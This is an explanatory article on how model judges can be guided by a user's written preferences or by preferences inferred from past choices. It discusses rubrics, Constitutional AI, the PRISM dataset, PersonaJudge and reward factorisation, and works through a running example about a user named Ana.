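# User-written preferences and preferences inferred from choices as guidance for model judges

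## Two sources of guidance for a model judge

A model judge is a large language model that scores answers from AI systems or picks the better of two. Developers use model judges to compare systems, build benchmarks and train new models, because a judge can evaluate far more answers than a panel of people could. Most judges are meant to give the verdict that people in general would give. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) object in *PERSONAJUDGE* that a judge that matches the consensus will not necessarily match any individual, because readers apply different criteria to the same text and their disagreements are often meaningful.

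A model judge can try to give the verdict that one particular person would give. To do this, it needs information about that person's preferences, which can come from the person's written description of them or from the person's past choices between actual answers. The two sources can lead to opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

In the simplest set-up, the judge sees only a request and the candidate answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) separates direct assessment, where the judge gives an answer an absolute score, from pairwise ranking, where it chooses between two answers to the same request. Without further guidance, the model applies whatever standard it learned in training. A developer can change that standard by showing the judge example pairs with the correct verdicts, or by giving it a rubric.

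A rubric is the set of written criteria that a model judge has to apply. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes it as R(x) = {c₁, …, c_K}, meaning that for a request x there are K criteria in ordinary language, each naming something to check, such as correctness or clarity. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds the arithmetic. Each criterion gₖ returns 1 if the answer R to the request P meets it and 0 if not. Each criterion also has a weight wₖ, and the answer's score is

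f(P, R) = w₁g₁(P, R) + w₂g₂(P, R) + … + wₘgₘ(P, R).

A judge can add up each answer's scores and pick the answer with the higher total, but not every judge works this way. The prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) lists all the criteria at once, notes that some of them will not apply, and has the model weigh the rest before giving a single verdict. The rubric then defines what the judge looks at but not how much each criterion counts. This is one reason *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) concludes that a list of principles is not by itself a complete decision rule.

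A pairwise comparison records a request, two answers to it, and which answer a person preferred. Some datasets allow a third outcome; for example, He and colleagues let their annotators mark a pair as neutral. The builder of a judge can use some of a person's comparisons to construct it and reserve others to test it. The reserved comparisons are called held-out choices.

### From developers' rules to users' rules

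The practice of giving a judge written principles goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. Their team at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One principle was for the model to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

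In the judging step, an assistant model produced two answers to a provocative request. A second model received the conversation, one principle drawn at random from the 16, and the two answers as options A and B. The researchers stored each pair of answers as a training example, along with the probability the second model gave to each option. They mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and used them to train a preference model, which assigns a score to any answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that scored well.

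Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. They thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles and adapt them to where and why each system is used. Developers' texts still serve as rubrics. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the complete published constitution of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and tells the model to choose the best of several answers by the constitution's principles.

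*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's choices and has a model infer principles that would explain them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) extends that method with the reasons people gave for their choices and their general statements about how AI should behave, but it still produces one constitution for many people. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) lets individual users select ready-made rule sets and set how strictly each one applies, so they have a say over the rules without having to write them. A personal constitution goes further. It is a short list of principles, in one user's own words, for how an AI system should answer that user.

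### Why build a judge for one person

Asking the person each time would be more reliable, but it does not scale. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier, and each person talked with four models and judged them. Participants earned £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, so pay alone came to roughly £5,500 for one test of four models. A developer who adjusts a model and wants to know whether the same people like it better has to find and pay them again.

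Training needs far more verdicts than testing does. At a minute per comparison, one user would need over 3,000 hours to supply as many verdicts as the model in *Constitutional AI* produced about harmlessness. A judge that stood in for the user could supply them overnight. Researchers who develop personalisation methods already use such stand-ins, usually a language model playing the user, but it is less clear that these are good enough. In *PRISM-X*, a model playing each participant recovered the overall ranking of the four systems, but was much less accurate on individual judgements than the participants' own consistency would allow.

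He and colleagues also see a use in auditing, because an evaluator with a judge for each person can check whose views a benchmark leaves out.

### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what a person says they want. It may be a rating ("accuracy matters to me, 90 out of 100"), a free-text description, or a request in the middle of a conversation. A revealed preference is what a person's choices or ratings of actual answers imply that they want. Economists reserve the second term for preferences that can be inferred from choices under explicit assumptions, so some researchers say "contextual" preferences when they only mean observed ratings. Work on model judges often uses the looser sense, but the economists' caution still applies, because inferring why a person chose one answer over another requires an assumption.

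These two kinds of evidence lead to three designs for a personal judge.

The most direct way to guide a model judge is to put the user's own words into the prompt and ask the model to apply them as a rubric. Commercial assistants do something similar with custom instructions, but there the model uses the text to write answers rather than judge them. Research prompts often combine the user's words with other evidence. For instance, one prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) supplies a self-description together with answers the user preferred in the past, so a good result from it would not show which of the two helped.

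Another design learns from the user's choices and never puts the result into words. The judge may simply see the choices as examples. In *EpiPersona* (2026) the prompt contains some of the user's earlier conversations, each with both answers and the one the user took, and then a new pair, and the model has to infer which answer this user is more likely to choose. Alternatively, a statistical model can fit numbers to the choices, such as a feature weight that records how much the length of an answer moves this person's ratings. Either way nobody, including the user, gets a sentence that they could read and correct. (The judge of He and colleagues can also see people's spoken explanations of their past choices, which brings words back in. In its plainest version it sees the verdicts alone.)

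The remaining design also starts with the user's choices but turns them into text. A model proposes extracted principles, which are natural-language criteria that would explain those choices, and the judge uses them as its rubric. The evidence is the same as in the previous design, but the principles form a personal constitution that the user can inspect and delete lines from.

### An example: Ana

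Suppose a user, Ana, writes the instruction "keep it short and don't flatter me". She then compares ten pairs of answers and picks the longer answer in seven of them.

A new pair of answers responds to Ana's question about how to remove limescale from a kettle. The shorter answer tells her in 25 words to boil equal parts of water and vinegar, leave the mixture for an hour and rinse. The longer answer, at 80 words, gives the same steps, explains why the acid works, suggests citric acid for anyone who dislikes the smell of vinegar, and warns that a full kettle may boil over. Neither answer flatters her.

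| What the judge has | How it treats the kettle pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's line of instructions | Both answers avoid flattery; only one is short | Shorter answer |
| Her ten choices, as examples or as a feature weight | She usually takes the longer answer | Longer answer |
| A principle extracted from the ten choices, such as "select the answer that explains more" | Only one answer explains anything | Longer answer |

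With the weighted sum above and a weight of 1 on each of Ana's two wishes, the shorter answer scores 2 and the longer one scores 1. A judge that learned from her choices prefers the longer answer. The judge with the extracted principle does too, but the two judges might disagree on the next pair. "Select the answer that explains more" and "select the longer answer" lead to different choices when a long answer is mostly padding, and ten choices may not be enough to tell which one describes Ana.

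Ten choices are also weak evidence because someone with no preference about length, choosing at random, would still take the longer answer in 7 or more of 10 pairs about 17% of the time (176 of the 1,024 possible sequences). So the judge that follows Ana's choices could be following noise. The judge that follows her words has a different weakness, because "short" doesn't specify a length. She may have had 600-word essays in mind when she wrote it, and 80 words may be short by her standards.

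The two sources also cover different preferences, so a builder who discards either one loses information even when they don't conflict. If none of the ten pairs contained a flattering answer, Ana's choices hold no information about flattery, and only her instruction can guide a judge on it. Her choices, however, may reflect a liking for worked examples or numbered steps that she never thought to mention.

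The builder can measure how well each judge predicts Ana's choices by holding back some of her comparisons and calculating the share of those pairs that the judge orders as she did. This share is the judge's pairwise accuracy. It would not show whether Ana is better served by what she picks or by what she asked for.

### The PRISM dataset

Running that test on real people requires statements and choices from the same individuals. Few datasets have both, so much of the evidence comes from one that does, PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They used Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. The sample includes groups matched to census figures for the United Kingdom and the United States.

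Participants began with a survey. They used eight sliders to show how far they agreed that it is important for a language model to be, for example, factual and informative, safe, or creative. They also wrote 2–5 sentences describing how an AI system should behave, as if they were giving it core principles to follow in every task. The researchers call these texts constitutions. In a separate box, participants described their own values.

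Participants then held 8,011 conversations. Each participant was asked to hold two on any subject, two on something that touched their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant rated two of its answers at each later turn. At the end of the conversation, the participant rated the preferred opening answer on seven of the eight survey attributes, said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, and wrote feedback.

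Ratings convert easily into pairwise comparisons. If Ana had rated four answers 80, 55, 40 and 20, her ratings would give six ordered pairs. The opening turns of six conversations would give up to 36 pairs, but these would carry less information than 36 separate choices because pairs from the same conversation share a request and overlap.

PRISM has limits that matter for a question like Ana's. Its models date from 2023, and people may react differently to the fluent and often much longer answers of current systems. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. The models did not fully comply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a median of 57 words in the opening answers they analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The dataset still provides little evidence about readers who want 100 words and get 600, which is probably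 the situation that makes people write "keep it short".

About 61% of the conversations in Chen and colleagues' sample were about values or controversies, so requests like the one about the kettle are under-represented. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who skewed White, Western and educated. They stated their priorities only once, before seeing any answers.

The most awkward limit for a personal judge is how little history each person provides. Chen and colleagues could use ratings from 1,396 participants, with a median of six conversations each and a maximum of seven. That is enough to study how statements and choices relate across many people, but very little for learning one person's tastes. If a judge trained on someone's PRISM choices performs poorly, the cause may be too little data rather than the idea of learning from choices.

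## Asking the user to write down preferences

A judge can use a written statement of preferences before the user has compared any answers, which helps when people have as little history as the PRISM participants. But people can state a preference in different forms, and some forms make the judge guess far more than others.

### Ratings, principles, requests and explanations

An importance rating is the quickest statement to collect. Ana might set a slider for "concise" to 80 out of 100 and one for "creative" to 30. In a weighted sum of criteria, her ratings supply the weights wₖ but not the criteria gₖ. A judge can weight conciseness above creativity, but it still has no test for whether 80 words about a kettle are concise.

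The ratings may also concern attributes that never come up. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues found no strong correlation between how important participants rated an attribute in the survey and how much they later said it influenced their choices. They suggest that someone who cares about safety may have no conversations where safety is at issue, or may find none of the answers safe. In either case, the rating is honest but doesn't help in picking an answer. Participants may also have struggled to specify what they wanted in the abstract.

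A preferred level is more useful to a judge than an importance rating because it gives the judge a target to compare the answer with. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised answers, assigns each user a preferred value from 1 to 5 on attributes such as the complexity of terminology. It then turns that value into a description of what each score means for that user. For someone at level 2, an answer in plain language throughout scores 5, one with occasional unnecessary technical terms scores 3, and one full of jargon scores 1.

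Free text usually supplies criteria without weights, the opposite of importance ratings. The PRISM question asked for traits the AI should show, behaviour to avoid, and any differences between contexts such as professional help and storytelling. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues used a model to sort the returning participants' texts and found six recurring dimensions: length, factual honesty, civility, neutrality, content restrictions and human warmth. A preference about length or warmth can distinguish one user from another. "Always tell the truth" probably describes Ana's preference accurately, but it also describes nearly everyone else's, so it is of little use to a personal judge.

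When a user types a concrete request such as "shorter" under an answer, the judge can interpret it relative to that answer. If the answer had 300 words, the judge can infer that 300 was too many for that question, but not whether the user always wants less or was just in a hurry. Still, in the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that requests about length corresponded to how much length affected people's ratings.

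Judges also assess length fairly well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares model judges with human labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored answers. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges reached 0.58–0.69 for verbosity and at most 0.33 for three other attributes. The labels may explain part of this gap. Human scores for correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness, so a judge that applied the written definition of correctness would have disagreed with the human labels.

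Users can also explain a judgment on a particular example. If Ana says she chose the longer kettle answer because it warned about boiling over, a judge no longer has to guess whether she prefers long answers or answers that explain more, because she gave a different reason. But explanations take longer to collect than clicks, and people may give a plausible reason instead of their actual one.

### What users can write in deployed assistants

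Many people have already written down some of their preferences in an AI assistant's settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users can write up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that users describe their role and preferred tone and formats there, and keep details of the current task in the chat. This is also sensible advice for a personal constitution, because a judge will apply the constitution to requests the user hasn't thought of yet.

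OpenAI states both that changes to these instructions apply to existing conversations and that they affect only future ones, so it isn't clear when a change takes effect. A builder comparing a user's old instructions with the answers the user rated at the time would need to know which version the model had received.

Instructions also have to fit with other sources of guidance. ChatGPT users can pick a preset personality, such as "Efficient" or "Candid". OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains that a saved memory may override the personality's style, that instructions given during a chat can adjust it, and that the personality doesn't control the tone of an email draft or a piece of code. OpenAI's own rules take priority over all of these. Under *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and the model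 should follow the higher level when they conflict. When a user's text is copied into a judge's prompt, these rules don't come with it, so the builder has to decide what the text covers and what overrides it.

Users can write instructions for Claude that apply to their whole account and separate ones for a single project, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. They can also choose a style that governs only how Claude formats and delivers its answers. Users don't have to describe the style themselves, because Claude can generate one from uploaded writing, as Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* explains.

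Google's Gemini stores short statements, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" or a reminder that the user doesn't own a car (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). When Gemini uses one of these statements, it usually shows a label under the answer, although Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. A personal judge would benefit from the same feature, because a user who sees which statement decided a verdict can tell whether the statement or the judge caused the error.

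A judge could use the recipe instruction as a criterion almost unchanged. The statement about the car is a fact about the user's life, so a judge has to infer, for instance, that a day trip by train is a better suggestion than one by car.

A written preference may greatly improve an assistant's answers and still not help a judge choose between them. If the assistant has already applied "keep it short" to both answers in a pair, both will probably be short.

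### Working out a preference in dialogue

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) doubt the assumption behind all of these forms, that users know what they want and only have to write it down. They draw on psychology research which holds that people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences as they go. Their system therefore helps the user arrive at a preference before a model tries to apply it.

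The studies concerned the behaviour of simulated agents rather than written answers, but the steps would carry over.

1. The user names a value, such as respectfulness. The system groups a pool of recorded behaviours into clusters of similar ones and selects the recording nearest the centre of each cluster. The user therefore sees a few examples that differ from one another.
2. The user says whether the agent in each example behaved respectfully, and why, in one to three sentences.
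3. A language model proposes a hypothesis about which features the user relied on, and lists others to consider. The user replies to both. Anyone whose view has changed can go back and explain the first examples again.
4. The model then judges a second pool of behaviours and the system looks for the one it is least sure about. The user judges and explains that example, and the system repeats the search until the remaining uncertainty falls below a set threshold.
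5. The finished judge is a language model whose prompt contains the whole conversation, a description of the environment and the new behaviour to assess.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the system, gives an example of the third step. Agents move around a grid of orchards, each with an owner, and the user has objected to an agent that wandered onto a neighbour's land. The model suggests that staying in its own orchard makes an agent respectful, then asks whether the user also cares about picking up garbage or stealing apples. If none of the first examples contained a theft, this question may be the user's only chance to mention it.

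For the fourth step, the system takes the probability p₁ that the model gives to the label "respectful" and the probability p₀ that it gives to "disrespectful", and calculates

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|.

When the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, U is 0.10. When they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.90 and the system asks the user a question. The judge also uses these probabilities for its final verdict, approving the behaviour if p₁ is larger than p₀. A weakness of this method is that the system only asks when the model is unsure, so it doesn't ask when the model has misunderstood the user but is confident.

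### Two studies of the guided method

Blair and colleagues tested the method with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 participants decided whether an agent picking apples among three others behaved respectfully. In the second, the other 9 chose what an autonomous car should do when every option might harm someone. Each participant went through the dialogue and then labelled 50 scenarios, some of which the researchers kept for testing. To save time, they allowed only one repetition of the reflection step and one round of questions about uncertain cases.

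The system ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind current ones. (The 2024 account names GPT-4 Turbo for the step that proposes hypotheses.)

The closest comparison was a judge that used examples selected in the same way and the user's explanations, but no reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labelled scenarios per person. The table gives the networks' results with all 30.

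| Judge | Examples per person | Respectful agents: balanced accuracy | Car dilemmas: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompted with the whole dialogue | 4 (agents), 6 (cars) | 68% | 65% |
| Model prompted with examples and explanations | 4 (agents), 6 (cars) | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on all participants' labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

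Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing gives 50%.

The dialogue added 9 percentage points in the first study, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13. In the second it added 12 points, but with only nine people the interval runs from 4 to 27.

The networks did badly on respect and well on the car dilemmas, probably because participants agreed less about respect. In the first study, Blair and colleagues counted 12 features that participants used to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set, so a network trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than chance. In the second study, 8 of the 9 participants wanted to minimise casualties and 8 cared about traffic rules, so a network could learn most of what it needed from anyone's labels.

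The dialogue lasted about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. At the participants' labelling speed, 30 labels would have taken about eight and seven minutes, respectively. Plain labels therefore gave a more accurate judge for the car dilemmas in less than half the time, though the dialogue was worth the extra minutes for respect.

Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Some of the judge's measured accuracy may therefore come from users adopting the model's criteria, rather than from the judge learning the users' original ones. That may be fine if people endorse the change, but a builder who wants to know what Ana thought before she used the system would have to collect some of her labels first.

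Neither study involved judging written answers from an AI system, which Blair and colleagues leave to future work. The studies also don't show whether a stronger model would get more out of the same dialogue or do so well with the explanations alone that the dialogue adds less.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which the model asks the user open questions, or invents borderline cases and asks the user to judge them. In trials on content recommendation, moral reasoning and email address validation, GATE often drew out more useful information than prompts people wrote unaided, and people found it took less effort. A system like GATE might ask Ana whether she wants safety warnings in a short answer, whereas Blair and colleagues' method would show her the kettle answers first and then ask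 what she had noticed.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a tool that helps developers write criteria for model judges. When nine practitioners tried it, the researchers saw that people needed criteria to grade outputs but also revised their criteria as they graded. Some criteria made sense only in light of particular outputs. The researchers called this "criteria drift". It suggests treating anything a user writes before seeing answers as a first draft, and asking again after the first batch of verdicts.

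### Whether written preferences last

Written preferences can remain accurate for about two years, even if people revise their criteria within one session. In *PRISM-X*, about 22 months after the original survey, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants the description of ideal AI behaviour that each had written in 2023. 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences, although they had much more experience with the technology by then. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

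The researchers then invited them to edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, and 46.8% did. They changed 121 characters on average, roughly one sentence. At least 206 of the 530 must have agreed with their old statement and edited it anyway. Some only corrected the spelling, while others added an exception to an absolute rule or made a rule depend on the topic or task. Evidently, people can agree that a statement "still represents my preferences" and still make changes that would alter a judge's verdict.

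The 92% should also be discounted somewhat, because people tend to stand by their own words when they see them, and a text that asks for honesty and politeness is easy to agree with. Having participants write a new statement without seeing the old one would be a harder test.

A user's stated preference can stay the same for years and still not predict their choices. Suppose Ana writes "be accurate" every year for a decade. If both answers about the kettle are accurate, her principle can't separate them, and she will choose on some other ground. She may also hold a preference sincerely but give it little weight when an answer has other merits. *Drift* (2025) provides a rough indication of how much this matters. It gave GPT-4 Turbo the PRISM participants' self-descriptions and stated preferences, and the model predicted individual preferences with about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing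 between two answers. The paper cautions that this was not a comprehensive analysis, and the model it used is old. The low accuracy could be due to vague statements or to the model's poor interpretation of them.

Another reason to ask people is that they prefer being asked. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI system for usefulness, control and comfort. Methods that rely on explicit input averaged 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, against 52.5 for methods that infer preferences passively.

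Kirk and colleagues counted ratings of outputs as explicit input too, and these scored only about 3 points below written instructions, so the gap doesn't show that people prefer written statements to choices. The passive group included demographics, psychological characteristics, full chat history (which scored about 64) and a camera that tracks facial expressions (about 36). So people seem comfortable with a judge that learns from choices they knowingly provide, and less comfortable with one that learns about them in the background.

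### Rewriting Ana's instruction

Ana's line, "keep it short and don't flatter me", would probably need no edits for two years. To make it usable, a builder has to add a scope (which requests it covers), a threshold (what counts as a pass) and an exception (when to set it aside). Some official examples already include some of these details. Anthropic's *Organization preferences in Claude for Government* suggests asking for "concise responses under 300 words" and for bullet points in lists of three or more items.

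Ana's two wishes might become:

| | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Requests for a fact or for instructions; leave out drafts, stories and requests that specify a length | All requests |
| Threshold | Pass at 60 words or fewer | Fail if any sentence praises Ana or her question |
| Exception | Don't count warnings about injury or damage | If Ana asks for an opinion on her work, allow praise that names what is good about it |

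Both kettle answers pass the flattery criterion. The 25-word answer also passes on length. The other answer has 80 words, and if 15 of them are the warning about boiling over, the remaining 65 count towards the limit and the answer fails, so the judge picks the shorter one. Had the builder set the limit at 70 words, both answers would have passed and the length criterion would not have distinguished them. The builder has to ask Ana which limit fits, and a good way to do that is to show her the kettle pair and ask whether the second answer is too long.

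The judge's prompt has to include a rule that two answers tie on a criterion if both meet it. One prompt in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* has a model vote for A, B or "None" on each principle, but it allows "None" only when the principle can't apply to either text and instructs the model to choose the better fit when uncertain. Given the criterion "keep it short", a judge using that prompt would vote for a 25-word answer over a 30-word one, though Ana would hardly notice the difference. Cases where Ana's criteria favour different answers are a separate problem.

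The scope of a preference, meaning the requests it applies to, needs similar care. *PReMISE* includes a separate check in which a model sees the request and a criterion and decides whether the criterion is relevant. Almost any answer can be judged on whether it is short, so an instruction to be short, with no stated scope, would pass this check even when Ana asks for a bedtime story. If the scope is written into the criterion, the check can exclude the criterion for that request.

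A model could do this rewriting for her. Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* describes a button that expands a few words into fuller instructions for a custom assistant. But each added detail is a guess about what Ana wants until she approves it. She never mentioned warnings, for example, and may not want them. A builder can show her the expanded criteria next to a few verdicts based on them, so she can correct a limit or delete an exception before the judge is put to use.

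## Learning preferences from choices without writing them down

Ana could also leave her criteria unwritten and let the judge work from her ten choices. Ten choices are too few on their own, so the judge also has to draw on a language model's general training or on other users' choices.

### Past choices as examples in the prompt

Showing the judge some of Ana's past comparisons as examples requires no training. The judge already has a general sense of what people like, and the examples adjust it to Ana's preferences.

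He and colleagues tested this with 32 professional annotators, who compared answers from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Twenty-one annotators judged which answer was more helpful and 21 judged which was more harmless; ten did both. Each made 100 judgments per task, choosing answer A, answer B or neutral. The researchers used 40 of these as a pool of examples and tested the judge on the other 60.

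Their judge, PersonaJudge, works in two rounds.

1. The prompt shows between one and eight of the person's past comparisons, labelled "has a preference" or "no preference", in equal numbers where possible. The model decides whether the person would have a preference about the new pair. If not, the verdict is neutral.
2. If so, a second prompt shows only comparisons where the person took a side, and the model decides which answer they would take.

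The first round makes neutral an explicit option, which matters because model judges rarely use it. Without examples, the four models in the study called at most 4% of pairs neutral, while the annotators called 44% neutral on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness. Examples raised the models' share to between 10% and 20%, still well below the annotators' rates.

An example can include more than the verdict. The researchers logged each annotator's clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud. The table shows how often the judge's verdict matched the person's, averaged over the four models and over one, two, four and eight examples. Random guessing among the three options would match 33% of the time.

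| What the judge sees | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts, interface records and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Adding reasons to the bare verdicts gained 3.6 percentage points on helpfulness, which was statistically significant, and 1.6 on harmlessness, which was not. Adding interface records tended to make results worse. He and colleagues suggest that clicks reflect opinions too indirectly, and that summaries such as total reading time might work better than raw logs.

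Annotators took just under a minute to give a verdict, however, and another four and a half to five minutes to explain it, so they could have made about five more comparisons in the time each explanation took. It is unclear whether the extra comparisons would have helped, because accuracy levelled off after four examples.

The researchers recommend eight examples with reasons and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. This combination matched 58.1% of verdicts on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without examples. The combination's scores are probably inflated because it was one of the best of 64. After a correction for the number of combinations, only three showed a significant gain on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness.

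Some of the gain comes from using the individual's own examples. When the researchers replaced these with examples from other annotators, accuracy fell by about 3 points on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness. In about a fifth of cases, the person disagreed with the majority verdict on a pair. PersonaJudge got 36–37% of these cases right, whereas a judge that always follows the majority would get them all wrong.

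But PersonaJudge was not significantly better than a rule that always gives the person's most frequent verdict. The rule scored about 50% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, while PersonaJudge averaged 48% and 51%. The rule would be useless as a judge because it never picks an answer for anyone who is usually neutral. A judge that can't clearly beat it has learned little about what the person likes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may learn more from the same examples.

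### What ten choices can establish

Other methods treat each choice as evidence about a hidden score, usually called a reward. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, u) = σ(r_u(x, y₁) − r_u(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The left-hand side is the probability that user u prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the request x. The reward r_u(x, y) measures how much u likes the answer y to that request. The sigmoid function σ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability, which is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if y₁'s reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

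The model allows for some inconsistency, since a user will sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward. But it assumes that a reward generates the user's preferences, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out. If Ana reliably preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards could reproduce her choices.

In the simplest version for Ana, only length matters, and the longer answer always leads by the same amount w. The probability that she takes it is then σ(w), which makes w the log-odds of choosing the longer answer. She took it in 7 of 10 pairs, so

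w = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, with a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/3) ≈ 0.69.

The 95% interval for w is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.69, or about −0.5 to 2.2. Applying σ to both ends gives a probability between about 38% and 90% that Ana chooses the longer answer. She may have a mild preference for short answers, no preference, or a very strong preference for long ones.

If she kept choosing the longer answer 70% of the time, 30 comparisons would narrow the range to 52–84%, which only just rules out indifference. With 100 comparisons it would be 60–78%.

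That is the uncertainty about a single feature weight, and a useful judge needs several. Suppose that in all ten pairs the longer answer also explained more. The choices then only show that the weights for length and explanation add up to about 0.85. Any split fits equally well, including one where Ana dislikes length but accepts it to get the explanations. More pairs of the same kind would not show which split is right.

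### Rewards built from shared components

Ten choices go further if the judge already has a short list of the ways in which people's tastes differ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn such a list from many users and then estimate only how much each item matters to a new one. The reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y) = w_u1 f₁(x, y) + … + w_uJ f_J(x, y).

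Here f(x, y) is a list of J scores, or components, that a neural network shared by all users calculates for the answer y to the request x. Each user u has their own weights w_u, and a negative weight means that the user dislikes what the component measures. The formula has the same form as a rubric with weighted criteria, except that nobody writes the criteria, and training determines what each component measures.

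Suppose there are two components, which happen to track how elaborate and how formal an answer is. The short kettle answer scores −1 and 0 on them, and the long one scores 1 and 0.5. For a user with weights 0.4 and 0.2, the long answer leads by 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a 71% chance that the user chooses it. For a user with weights −0.4 and 0.2, the long answer trails by 0.7 and the chance is 33%.

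Shenfeld and colleagues fit the model in stages.

1. They arrange past choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a technique for approximating a large table by a few underlying patterns, gives starting values for the weights and components.
2. They adjust both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. A penalty on large weights keeps the numbers stable, because doubling every component and halving every weight would leave all the rewards unchanged.
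3. When a new user arrives, the components stay fixed and the system only has to find the weights. It looks for the w_u that maximises Σₛ log σ(w_u · dₛ) − (c/2)‖w_u‖². In this expression, dₛ is the chosen answer's component scores minus the rejected answer's in comparison s, ‖w_u‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty.
4. After each choice, the system generates the next pair to test whatever combination of weights it is least sure about.

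The last step could help with Ana's problem. If the components distinguish length from explanation, it would tend to produce pairs that separate the two. In the researchers' tests, 15 comparisons selected this way were more useful than 40 random ones.

They also compared the method with a separate reward model for each user, which did badly and needed about 25 times as much data to match the method's performance. Adding components beyond six helped little, even with 40 choices per user. So a realistic judge for Ana might have to estimate six weights from her ten choices.

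These results come from language models simulating users. The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and then showed them 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default answer and one tailored to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the tailored answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

This result is encouraging because the components came entirely from simulated users. But the experiment tests whether the weights can improve an answer, whereas a judge has to predict a choice between two existing answers. The volunteers also never saw answers tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

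Learning the components requires many people to compare the same answers. PRISM has almost no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add verdicts until each prompt had 50.

### Starting from what other users like

The shared components determine which differences the judge looks for. The judge can also use other users' weights to predict Ana's choices before she has made any.

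Suppose earlier users' log-odds of choosing the longer answer average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The judge can combine this average with Ana's own 0.85 by weighting each by one over its variance. The weights are 4 for the other users and 2.1 for Ana, so most of the precision in the combined estimate comes from the other users. The result is 0.55, and the 95% range for Ana's probability of choosing the longer answer shrinks from 38–90% to 44–79%.

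If the other users' average were −0.8 instead, the same calculation would give −0.23. The judge would then expect Ana to choose the shorter answer, although she took the longer one in 7 of 10 pairs. Using the average improves the prediction if her seven choices were mostly luck, but makes it worse if her preferences really differ from other people's.

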